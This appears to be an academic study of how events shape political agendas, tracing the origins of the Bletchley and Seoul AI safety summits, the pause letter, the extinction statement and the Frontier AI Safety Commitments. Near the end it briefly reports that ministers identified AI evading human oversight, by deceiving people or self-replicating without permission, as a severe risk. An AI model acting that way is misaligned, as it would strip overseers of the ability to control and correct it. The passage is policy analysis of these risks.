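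Elias Carrillo (2019), in *Agenda dynamics in the European Union*, traced the European Council's attention to organised crime from 1983 to 2013 and expected focusing events to drive it regularly. Attention jumped and collapsed, with peaks in 1995, 1999 and 2004, but focusing events ranked only in the middle among the 137 observed triggers. About a quarter of the triggers were signals from other politicians, such as a proposal from the European Commission or an initiative by two member states, and another quarter were business carried over from earlier decisions. Focusing events were the leading trigger only in 2004, the year of the Madrid train bombings. The highest peak, in 1999, had more to do with a new treaty that required the EU to create a common area of justice and security.

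A count of the events that documents cite can miss events that influenced the agenda indirectly. Organised crime became a permanent item on the European Council's agenda in 1993, the year after bombs killed Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, two Italian judges who had prosecuted the Sicilian Mafia. Scholars cited by Elias Carrillo credit the murders with helping to make organised crime a European problem. Yet Elias Carrillo's list of triggers for 1993 includes the Maastricht Treaty, political signals, inherited business and public concern, but no focusing events. The murders may have added to that public concern, or prompted politicians to write plans that later reached the leaders without any mention of the judges.

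Crises that build up slowly have received little attention until they reach a breaking point. *Political attention in the Council of the European Union* introduced a dataset of more than 70,000 meetings held between 1995 and 2014 by the working parties that support the EU's ministers. In *Data on political attention in the Council illustrates the EU's failure*, Häge reports that ministers paid relatively little attention to the financial and migration issues until after each crisis had begun. This resembles the long under-reaction that Baumgartner and Jones describe. It also shows that a financial crisis can shift attention. The study of external events could not detect this because its list left out the 2008 crisis. The list also omits the oil spills from the *Amoco Cadiz* in 1978 and the *Prestige* in 2002, although the European Council discussed both.

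Some topics gain attention without a crisis. The European Council regularly gives about half of its attention to foreign affairs, the economy and the running of the EU. Alexandrova found in *Explaining political attention allocation with the help of issue character* that other topics gained attention when leaders presented them as economic questions. In 2000, for instance, employment and social policy took up much of the agenda as part of a programme of economic reform. Leaders emphasised economics more when left-wing parties were stronger among the member governments and when public deficits were growing. A deficit is what Kingdon calls an indicator, so this is quantitative evidence for the main alternative explanation to focusing events.

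Another possible explanation for what leaders discuss is which country chairs the meeting. Until December 2009, member states took turns chairing the European Council for six months each, and researchers disagreed about whether they used the position to promote national interests. Alexandrova Petrova (2014) tested this with Arco Timmermans in *Agenda Setting in the European Council*, the doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the events study. They compared the Conclusions with the annual government speeches of Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. None of the five was more successful at matching the European agenda to its own priorities during its presidency than as an ordinary member.

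This test is convincing because it compares a country's presidency with its ordinary membership. If the agenda matched French priorities just as closely under a Danish presidency, a match during the French presidency would prove little. Nobody can yet make the same comparison for the AI summits, because no country has been the main host twice. The result probably does not apply to the summits either, because an EU president inherited unfinished business, needed consensus and was expected to be neutral, whereas an AI summit's host can choose the theme and the guests.

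### Events in AI policy

The best quantitative evidence on AI comes from national policy. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded 63 AI policy documents that the US federal government had collected on its AI website. The documents, published between 2016 and 2020 and totaling about 2,300 pages, included strategies, technical reports and statements of ethical principles. Schiff recorded the problems, solutions, indicators and focusing events mentioned in each paragraph. The study classed events as "traditional" if they concerned technical advances, games, military and geopolitical developments, adoption by industry and government, or warnings from experts, and as "transformative" if they were scandals, disasters or protests.

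Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, and only ten mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest. Nearly 96 per cent of the events mentioned were traditional. By then, the press had covered wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition, sexist hiring algorithms and crashes of self-driving cars, but very few of these appeared in the documents. When federal officials used events to explain why AI mattered, they chose ones that showed progress or foreign competition. Most of those would not meet Birkland's criterion of harm, and Schiff acknowledges using a broader definition than his.

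Ethical concerns nevertheless appeared in 57 of the 63 documents, almost as many as the 59 that discussed innovation. Ethics had therefore become a standard subject of federal AI policy with hardly any reference to incidents, but it was usually secondary. Innovation was the dominant theme in 40 documents and ethics in 12, and officials often justified ethical measures as a way to win public trust and speed up adoption. Structural risks that produce no event need someone to measure them, but the indicators in the documents did little to correct the imbalance. About 84 per cent of them concerned matters such as the economy, education and technical performance, and only 13 documents cited any measure of harm, poverty or unfairness.

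The study has clear limits. Schiff did all the coding alone, and almost all the documents come from the executive branch, where officials may be less inclined than legislators to dwell on a scandal. Incidents could have influenced voters or members of Congress without appearing in an agency's strategy. The documents also predate ChatGPT.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines how AI became a partisan issue in American state legislatures. It uses a survey of 129 state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022 and a study of four AI laws passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022. It identifies four things that can set the parties against each other: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing area of policy the issue becomes attached to. Events are not among the four,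 but the study did not set out to test their effect, so their absence is little evidence of how much they matter.

One of the cases does show an incident influencing legislators. In 2019, Idaho legislators debated a bill on software that predicts whether a defendant can safely be released before trial. One opponent dismissed algorithmic bias as "a theoretical potential problem". A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union then described a 2017 lawsuit against the state over algorithms used in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The story interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because it showed that Idaho had already had trouble with this sort of technology. Legislators later passed an amended version unanimously.

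The lawsuit was two years old and concerned a different service, so it explains neither the timing nor the subject of the bill. Much of the push for the bill came from the American Bail Coalition, a trade group whose members stood to lose business if courts released more defendants without bail. The group helped draft the bill and argued for it in committee. The incident gave it a persuasive example for a proposal it was already sponsoring, much as one would expect from Kingdon's framework.

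The survey also suggests that concern about AI was widespread before ChatGPT. Of the legislators who answered, 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, and 73 per cent regarded its social and ethical risks as a major concern. Only about 2 per cent of those invited took part, and they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Still, the answers fit Kingdon's caution about symbols.

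### Applying the results to AI summits

The European Council discusses everything from wars to fisheries, so an event must displace other urgent business to be mentioned at all. At an AI summit, every prominent AI event is relevant and a speaker can mention one without displacing anything else, so a mention shows much less. The amount of attention is more informative, especially whether the host gave the event's subject a working group or a large part of the programme. In the European data, members' interests explained the amount of attention better than the event's severity did, which is a reason to examine closely what a summit's host stood to gain.

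AI summits are also much further apart than European Council meetings. The European Council usually meets within a few months of an event, and it can call an extraordinary meeting if leaders do not want to wait. An event that happens just after an AI summit has to hold attention for many months while newer events compete with it.

The EU's geography and main trading partners change slowly, so Alexandrova could treat "neighbouring" as a fairly stable feature of a country. The nearest equivalent for an AI summit might be whether an event involved the host's own companies or citizens, which changes with every host. The same incident could therefore dominate a summit in one country and go unmentioned in the next, even if it was equally serious for both.

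A similar model for AI summits would also need far more data. Alexandrova had 97 successful events to estimate the effects of several features. If AI events succeeded at the same 2 per cent rate, a list of 200 would include about four successes, too few to separate the effect of an event's severity from that of its location or timing.

AI events also lack an agreed measure of size. Alexandrova could compare an earthquake with a war by counting deaths, but most of the events that people associate with the AI summits killed nobody. Researchers could instead count users, financial losses or newspaper articles, but each measure would rank the events differently. ChatGPT's launch, for example, would rank near the top by number of users but below a fatal self-driving car crash by number of deaths. Newspaper articles are the easiest to count, but coverage is itself a form of attention, so using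 it to explain political attention would be partly circular.

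## The record of Bletchley: from an open letter to a summit

Dated documents can show what changed in the months before a summit. The British government's AI policy, published in March 2023, mentioned the danger of an AI catastrophe only in a line in a text box. In June, the government announced the Bletchley summit, an international meeting about that danger, and in September it set out the summit's objectives.

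### What the government thought in March

In April 2018, five years before the Bletchley summit, a House of Lords committee suggested a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). The committee wanted governments to discuss the ethical use of AI, but nobody organised the summit. The committee had considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature", such as biased algorithms and the market power of large technology companies.

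Rishi Sunak became prime minister in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, and in March OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4. On 29 March, the UK government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). An earlier government had promised the paper in 2021, so ChatGPT did not prompt it. Ministers had four months after the launch to change course, but they kept to the existing plan, under which regulators would supervise the use of AI in their own sectors, without new legislation at first. Ritchie and colleagues note that ministers thought it premature to take specific action on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots.

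Existential risk came up in a box about a proposed government unit for monitoring AI risks. The unit would watch for unlikely but severe dangers, including "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", meaning a system that could match people at almost any task. According to the next paragraph, a pro-innovation approach involves "tolerating a certain degree of risk". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published a response that quoted the reference to existential risks and called it encouraging.

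The white paper is a useful baseline for separating the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of later events. It came out four months after the chatbot's launch, and if ChatGPT's popularity had been enough to make catastrophic risk a priority, the paper should show more sign of it. Ministers did already want Britain to lead, and wrote that it needed to act quickly "to continue to lead the international conversation on AI governance".

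### The pause letter

On the day the white paper came out, Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused.

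The letter was a planned campaign. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote it in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and sent it out under embargo, although someone posted it on social media early. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that the letter could "help channel the political will" for other measures. The letter listed several, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, independent audits and public money for safety research, but not an international summit.

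Ritchie and colleagues record that Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, referred to the open letter in Parliament when he argued that companies should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. Dragoș Tudorache, who was helping to steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, later said that Sunak only began sounding the alarm in earnest after the letter. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) quotes him as saying that until then everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". The order of events fits his account, but Tudorache was a rival legislator who thought the British were doing too little, and he had no inside knowledge of Downing Street's reasons.

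The government's spending plans moved in the same direction. In the spring, the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the group that had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. The taskforce's purpose was at first mainly industrial, to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" in AI and encourage wide adoption of safe and reliable models, but within a few months it had become mainly a safety body.

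### The meeting of 24 May

On 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), is the most important document in the sequence because it predates the extinction statement by six days. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Sunak also told them that work on AI safety would increasingly be international, as the G7 had agreed at Hiroshima a few days earlier, and that Britain was well placed to lead the discussion. The joint statement does not mention a summit, but it already contains most of the argument for one.

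Later accounts disagree about who proposed the summit. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the company heads argued that Britain could lead one. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from economic opportunities to risks, and invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning.

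The dates in TIME's account don't fit. Sunak supposedly asked the three men why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but the declaration came out on 30 May, after the meeting. He may have seen it early, since the organisers had to collect signatures before publishing, in which case it could have influenced him before it was public. Or the sources may have merged two conversations, in which case the invitation to the summit may also belong to the later one. The joint statement is safer evidence than either account, because officials published it on the day of the meeting.

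### One sentence on 30 May, another on 7 June

The declaration was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, but no leader of Meta did. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed. Hinton had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

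The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to "open up discussion". Unlike the pause letter, the statement contained no policy that a company or government could reject. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for global action and new institutions, but in general terms.

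Eight days later, on 7 June, Sunak was in Washington to meet President Biden, and his office announced the summit for that autumn. The press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, refers to the statement without naming it. "Last week", officials wrote, "dozens of leading experts" had warned that AI could endanger humanity. The same sentence mentions pandemics and nuclear weapons, so the government clearly meant that statement.

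The release's mention of the statement proves that officials knew of it and thought it would help justify the summit, but not that it caused the decision. The rest of the release suggests otherwise. The government gave its reason in the paragraph before, where the words "That is why the UK is taking action" follow a remark about how fast AI was developing. Officials also cited the G7 talks and the May meeting with the company heads. The release includes supportive quotations from executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft and the British firm Faculty, which officials must have gathered beforehand. Ministers could have arranged all this in eight days, but it is more likely that their plans were well advanced before 30 May and that they added the experts' warning because it was recent.

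The statement could still have affected how people received the announcement. ITPro Today described policymakers as "in a state of panic" that June, and a summit on AI safety would have seemed stranger a few months earlier. *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, a response to the white paper from the London-based Centre for Long-Term Resilience, noted how much had happened since March, including greater concern about risks to society as a whole.

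### Narrowing the scope

According to the June announcement, the summit would "consider the risks of AI, including frontier systems", so the most capable models were only one part of the subject. Over the summer they became the whole subject. Researchers published proposals for "frontier AI regulation", which would apply only to the few models powerful enough to threaten public safety. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft formed a Frontier Model Forum, and the British government renamed its group the Frontier AI Taskforce. Markus Anderljung, one of the researchers behind the proposals, also co-wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow*, so its history comes partly from a participant.

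The idea suited a government that wanted to act on safety without burdening business. The most capable models needed so much computing power that very few companies could build them, so rules for those companies would not affect anyone else. Critics replied that such rules could concentrate power in the same few companies and divert effort towards speculative dangers.

In its introduction to the summit, the UK government defined AI safety broadly, to cover physical, psychological and economic harm at any scale from one person to the whole world. It then singled out two categories of risk: misuse, including biological attacks, cyberattacks and interference with critical systems, and loss of control over advanced systems that did not follow human values and intentions.

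The document also allowed for a few specialised systems with dangerous capabilities, because nobody could be sure that the riskiest AI would be general-purpose. Misinformation, bias and mass automation fell outside the main focus. The government said it did not mean to minimise these risks, but that existing international processes and national governments could best deal with them. It mentioned the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, and said Britain was handling the same risks through its white paper. Many civil society groups objected to this division of labour.

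On the eve of the summit, Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, gave ITPro Today the same explanation, that Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating work in forums such as the G7. This is plausible because disinformation was on the list of risks at the 24 May meeting and later moved to the list of matters for others. It means that Britain chose the summit's scope partly to fill a gap. If the G7 had already taken up loss of control, Britain might have picked a different subject, whatever the experts had said in May.

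### The programme and the outcomes

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme, released on 16 October, kept closely to this scope. On the first day, delegates would divide into eight roundtables. Three would cover misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control, and a fourth would cover risks from the integration of frontier AI into society. The other four would discuss what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. On the second day, Sunak would meet a small group of governments, companies and experts while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, met her counterparts.

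British officials published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI on 25 October. The next day, Sunak warned in a speech that humanity could, in an extreme and unlikely case, lose control of AI completely. Seven companies published their safety policies on 27 October. By the time about 150 people gathered at Bletchley Park on 1 November, officials had prepared much of what they would announce.

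Countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. They recognised particular risks from frontier AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology, agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers, and said that developers of the most capable models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. Ritchie and colleagues call it the first joint commitment on global AI risk from all the leading AI nations. China signed, which was a political choice by the host as well as by Beijing. Some Conservative politicians opposed inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without it would mean much less.

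On 2 November, the countries present agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The British technology department commissioned Bengio to chair it, with an advisory panel drawn from the participating countries. This gave him an official role in telling governments how dangerous the largest training runs were. Seven months earlier, he had called for a halt to those runs in the pause letter, which he had also advised on. He had signed the extinction statement as well.

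**Testing and the safety institutes.** Companies and several governments agreed that states should have a role in testing the next generation of models before release. Britain planned to do this through its AI Safety Institute, the new name for its existing taskforce. Sunak had obtained the three companies' promise of "early or priority access" to their models in the spring and announced it in June. According to TIME, officials then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property, and officials dropped the request when they found they could run their tests through a chat interface.

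The United States announced its own institute at the summit. Some British officials had hoped that other countries would strengthen the British taskforce instead, according to *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023). The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, placed the American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The British institute had £100 million, about ten times the American budget. Two days before the summit, President Biden had issued an executive order requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The summit gave both governments a date to work towards, but it is hard to say how much of this they would have done anyway.

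Participants discussed much stronger measures but left them for later summits. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists eight topics, including making voluntary commitments legally binding, having governments test models early in training, and presuming that some models are dangerous until their developers prove otherwise. Campaigners had wanted more. *Taking control* (2023), a paper from the month before, defined an "adequate" summit as one that acknowledged extinction risk and agreed in principle to limit the further scaling of AI. Governments at Bletchley acknowledged that frontier AI could be catastrophic but did not agree to any limit on its development.

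### Who had proposals ready

Several people were in a position to act as policy entrepreneurs in 2023, and some had also helped define the problem.

Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur and the chair of a British government research agency, was on first-name terms with the heads of the main AI companies. TIME describes him as a bridge between government and industry in the spring of 2023, when officials had no routine way of talking to OpenAI or Anthropic. He became one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit. He proposed that governments employ people who understood the technology. In an article published days before the summit, he hoped it would be a "catalytic moment" for building such capacity internationally. The safety institutes were closer to his proposal than to anything in the two open letters.

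Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, is the clearest link between the pause letter and the government. He signed the letter in March and wrote that people were "not powerless to slow down this race". In June, the government put him in charge of its taskforce. His views were well known when officials chose him, so his appointment is better evidence of the letter's influence than any mention of it in a speech.

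James Phillips had worked in Downing Street under Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser. In *Mind games*, Phillips (2023) recalls AI researchers telling his team that they were much closer to superintelligent systems than the public knew, and that some were frightened by their own work. His recollections show that concern about advanced AI had reached Downing Street years before ChatGPT, although it had little effect on published policy. In June 2023, he co-wrote *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), a report for the former politicians Tony Blair and William Hague that urged reorganising the British state around AI.

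The heads of the three companies had the most influence and the most to gain. They met Sunak, offered access to their models, and signed the extinction statement. Hassabis and Amodei then praised the summit in the government's press release. The episode fits Khanal and colleagues' description of large technology companies as policy entrepreneurs. The companies' fear may have been sincere, but a summit about future models, with voluntary testing as the remedy, required very little of them.

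### What Britain wanted anyway

Brexit is the oldest of the rival explanations. Theresa May's government had promised in 2017 to "lead the world in safe and ethical use of data and artificial intelligence", and its successors kept presenting AI as a field where Britain could use its freedom from EU rules. In the June press release, officials said that leaving the EU allowed Britain to act "more quickly and agilely", and that AI contributed £3.7 billion to the economy and employed 50,000 people. Brexit explains very well why Britain wanted to host an event, but it explains less well why ministers chose catastrophic risk as the subject, since a summit on innovation would have suited the white paper better.

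Sunak's own interest is part of the explanation. He had extensive connections in Silicon Valley, and by October his party was deeply unpopular and faced an election within fifteen months, so a summit offered him the role of a world leader. It was also a gamble. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, noted that US vice-president Kamala Harris confirmed her attendance only about a week beforehand. The institute's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* later observed that concrete announcements had not been certain. Sunak could have found a safer way to get good publicity, which is some reason to think that he took the danger from AI seriously.

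A third motive was access to companies. Critics told ITPro Today that Sunak's emphasis on distant dangers was a way to court technology firms while avoiding regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic had opened London offices in May, which the government advertised in the release. The negotiations over model weights also show how much officials depended on the companies' goodwill. But companies would have been just as willing to attend a trade fair, so this motive explains why the summit's outcomes were voluntary better than it explains the choice of subject.

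G7 leaders had already agreed at Hiroshima on a shared approach to AI, so international talks would have continued without Bletchley. Britain also needed a narrower subject of its own because the G7 was working on a general code of conduct, which it published two days before the summit.

### The four tests

Three candidates could have triggered the summit. For the decision to hold it, they compare as follows.

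| Candidate | Did it come first? | Did the June announcement cite it? | Did the summit match its content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release | Yes, by six months | Not by name | Loosely: general-purpose models were the subject |
| Pause letter | Yes, by ten weeks | No | Partly: oversight and safety research, but no pause |
| Extinction statement | By eight days, but after the 24 May meeting | Yes | Yes on the danger, but the statement offered no remedy |

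The extinction statement does best on citation and worst on timing. But it came well before the government published its objectives on 4 September, so it passes the timing test more easily as an influence on the summit's scope than as the cause of the summit. The pause letter came at the right time, but the government never acknowledged it in the announcement. Ministers had a reason not to, since they had no intention of supporting a pause.

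On the fourth test, the host's earlier plans explain its wish to lead and the taskforce's money, but not the focus on catastrophic risk, which had a very minor place in British policy on 29 March and a prominent one by 24 May. The pause letter, Hinton's resignation, the G7 meeting and private conversations with the companies all fell within those eight weeks, and the public record is not enough to separate their effects on this change.

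Cheung's claim that a perceived crisis changed the British approach is therefore about half right. Sunak's government changed its diplomacy and its capacity to test models, but hardly changed its position on regulation. In his October speech, Sunak said that companies should not be left "marking their own homework", but also that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

None of the three candidates was a focusing event in Birkland's sense. No accident or attack preceded the summit. ChatGPT's release met only some of his criteria, and it worked mainly as a symbol that made the experts' warnings easier to believe. The immediate trigger was a planned campaign, partly public and partly private, by researchers, non-profits and the companies. Without that campaign, Britain would probably still have sought a leading role in AI diplomacy and might well have hosted a summit, but that summit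 is much less likely to have been about losing control of AI.

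## The record of Seoul: prominent events and a largely inherited agenda

Seoul is a different case from Bletchley. Several prominent events happened between the two summits, but Britain and South Korea had settled most of the Seoul agenda before the last of them. If prominence alone could put an event on a summit's agenda, the Seoul documents should contain some sign of these events.

### Six months of events

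On 17 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Almost all the company's employees threatened to resign, and he had his job back within five days.

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on social media the same month. Convincing fakes like these, known as deepfakes, worried many governments because dozens of countries were holding elections that year.

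Three more events, all involving OpenAI, happened in the eight days before the Seoul summit opened on 21 May. On 13 May, the company launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. On 14 May, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and his colleague Jan Leike announced that they were leaving, as Fortune (2024) reported. They had led the "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping extremely capable AI systems under control. OpenAI confirmed on 17 May that it had disbanded the team, a process it had begun weeks earlier, according to Space War's *OpenAI disbands team devoted to artificial intelligence risks* (2024). On 20 May, the actress Scarlett Johansson said that one of ChatGPT's voices closely resembled hers, although she had turned down Altman's request to record one.

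### Where the agenda came from

At Bletchley, before any of these events, Britain had named South Korea as the next host. In the chair's summary, the UK government described the next meeting as a "mini virtual summit". Seoul therefore began as a follow-up meeting, with the stronger measures left over from Bletchley still to discuss.

South Korea's additions were almost as old. President Yoon Suk Yeol joined the Bletchley summit by video and argued that everyone should have a fair chance to compete and innovate, and that all of society should share the benefits of digital technology. The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Presents AI and Digital Directions to World Leaders* reported that he also told the other leaders about the Digital Bill of Rights, which his government had announced in September 2023. Its five principles were freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. The Ministry of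 Foreign Affairs' *Opening Remarks* at a forum alongside the Seoul summit traced the project back further, to Yoon's call in Paris in June 2023 for global rules on digital ethics and AI.

The two governments had combined these plans by 12 April 2024, when AI News (2024) reported their announcement of the summit. The UK government's press release, *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024), already contained the three themes of safety, innovation and inclusivity. According to the release, company heads would report on how they were keeping their Bletchley promises, and the summit would address "further commitments from developers on AI safety". Officials wrote this a month before the launch of GPT-4o and the departures from OpenAI.

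On the eve of the summit, Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of national security in Yoon's office, told reporters that participants would discuss AI's benefits as well as its risks "in a balanced manner" (Nam, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*). This wider agenda was a correction to Bletchley rather than a response to anything that had happened since. The correction was limited, because the hosts invited only the G7 countries, Singapore, Australia and a few international organisations to the leaders' session. Six South Korean civil society groups called this "an elite club of a few developed countries" (*South Korea, Britain host AI summit with safety top of agenda*, 2024).

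Joint hosting also affected the balance between the themes. British officials wrote that discussions would focus on safety, but Yoon and Sunak put innovation first in a joint newspaper article. They said governments could promote it by investing in computing and not regulating start-ups too heavily, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Joint Op-Ed Ahead of AI Seoul Summit*.

The ministers' programme had two sessions. One covered safety, including the work of the safety institutes and the interim scientific report commissioned at Bletchley. The other covered "sustainability and resilience", and the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme lists its subjects as energy and environmental threats, effects on the labour market, mass-produced disinformation and bias. Most of these are slow harms, and they reached the programme without a disaster. In April, Reuters had reported in *Second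 global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024), published by Daily Sabah, that attention had moved since Bletchley from existential risk to the data and electricity that AI consumes. Rising electricity use is an indicator in Kingdon's sense. The topic also suited South Korea, the host and a major chip manufacturer, whose science minister, Lee Jong-ho, ended the summit by promising to share the country's successes with low-power AI chips.

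*The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, found some merit in the criticism that the new topics on Seoul's wider agenda diluted what had made Bletchley unusual. Velasco makes the same point about the whole series in *The AI Summit Series*, arguing that senior people cannot attend every AI meeting and have less reason to choose one that resembles the others.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

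Sixteen companies signed the summit's best-known document. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

The full text of the commitments, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out what each company must include in the safety framework due before the Paris summit. A company has to assess the risks of its most capable models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it chose them and give specific examples. It must also describe the safeguards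 that will keep each model below the thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches one. The company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard is good enough to keep it below the thresholds.

Suppose a company decides it would be intolerable for a model to give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon, and its tests suggest that a new model could. The company adds filters and tests the model again. If the model still provides the help, the company must not release it, and if even keeping the model on its own servers is too dangerous, the company must stop developing it.

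The company makes most of these judgements itself, which is a problem. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, but it chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It can withhold commercially sensitive details, though it should still share them with trusted bodies, and it faces no penalty for breaking the promise.

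The commitments that companies signed at Seoul contained very little that was new. Their list of existing good practices, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour and protecting unreleased model weights, follows the eight voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, in the same order and nearly the same words. The thresholds came from company policies. Anthropic had published one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's vice-president Anna Makanju cited the framework when the company signed at Seoul. Her statement appears in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), where officials also acknowledged that the commitments drew on earlier work at Bletchley, the White House and the G7.

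Britain had helped to spread the idea of such thresholds by recommending them in a paper on good practice in October 2023. Participants at Bletchley also urged all frontier developers to publish safety policies. The Seoul text included the thresholds but left out a stronger idea, also raised at Bletchley, that some models should be presumed dangerous until proven safe.

Bletchley's record gave reason to doubt voluntary promises. Four developers had agreed there to let the British institute test models before release, but Politico reported in late April 2024 that three had yet to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that companies hold all the leverage in a voluntary system because they can walk away. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the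 Governance of AI, expected published frameworks to help the public judge whether each company was doing enough. Both can be right, because publishing a promise lets people see when a company fails to keep it but doesn't give anyone the power to prevent that failure.

The later record is mixed. More companies joined, and the British government added them to the official list on 7 February 2025, according to the update note to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). But the ITU reported that most of the original sixteen had not fully met the commitments by the Paris deadline. Companies have also rewritten their frameworks, which the Seoul text allows if they publicly explain why. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before the summit, Yoon and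 Sunak had written that they wanted global standards to "avoid a race to the bottom". Safeguards give weaker protection against such a race if a company may relax them in response to a competitor.

### What governments agreed

The leaders' Seoul Declaration mostly confirms the three themes and calls them "interrelated goals". The ministers were more specific and described two AI capabilities that could pose severe risks. One is giving meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, and the other is evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or self-replicating without permission. The ministers planned to work out, before Paris, the thresholds at which such risks would become severe. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) presents this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. The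 two capabilities correspond closely to misuse and loss of control, the two risks Britain had chosen for Bletchley. China took part in the ministers' discussions but did not sign.

Leaders also agreed to link their safety institutes in an international network. Members would share information about models, monitor safety incidents and develop compatible tests. This idea also predated Seoul. Yoon had spoken at Bletchley of cooperating with an "AI Safety Network" proposed there, and Britain and the United States had agreed to work together on AI safety in April 2024. The network began work at a meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founding statement cites the Seoul agreement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Kenya was among the founding members, although it had not signed that agreement.

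CSIS considered the network one of the summit's main achievements because it turned a British and American idea into an international one. The Oxford Martin School attributes the early results of the series partly to its regular schedule. The Seoul summit supports that view, since companies and officials had unfinished work and a deadline for having something to announce.

### Looking for traces of the events

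| Event | Before the April announcement? | Closest match in the summit's record |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal and return | Yes | Companies' promise to assign responsibility for safety |
| Election and celebrity deepfakes | Yes | Disinformation, as one item in a list; a remark by Yoon |
| GPT-4o | No | General remarks about fast progress |
| Departures from OpenAI's safety team | No | Companies' promise of "sufficient resources" for safety |
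| Dispute over Johansson's voice | No | A general reference to intellectual property |

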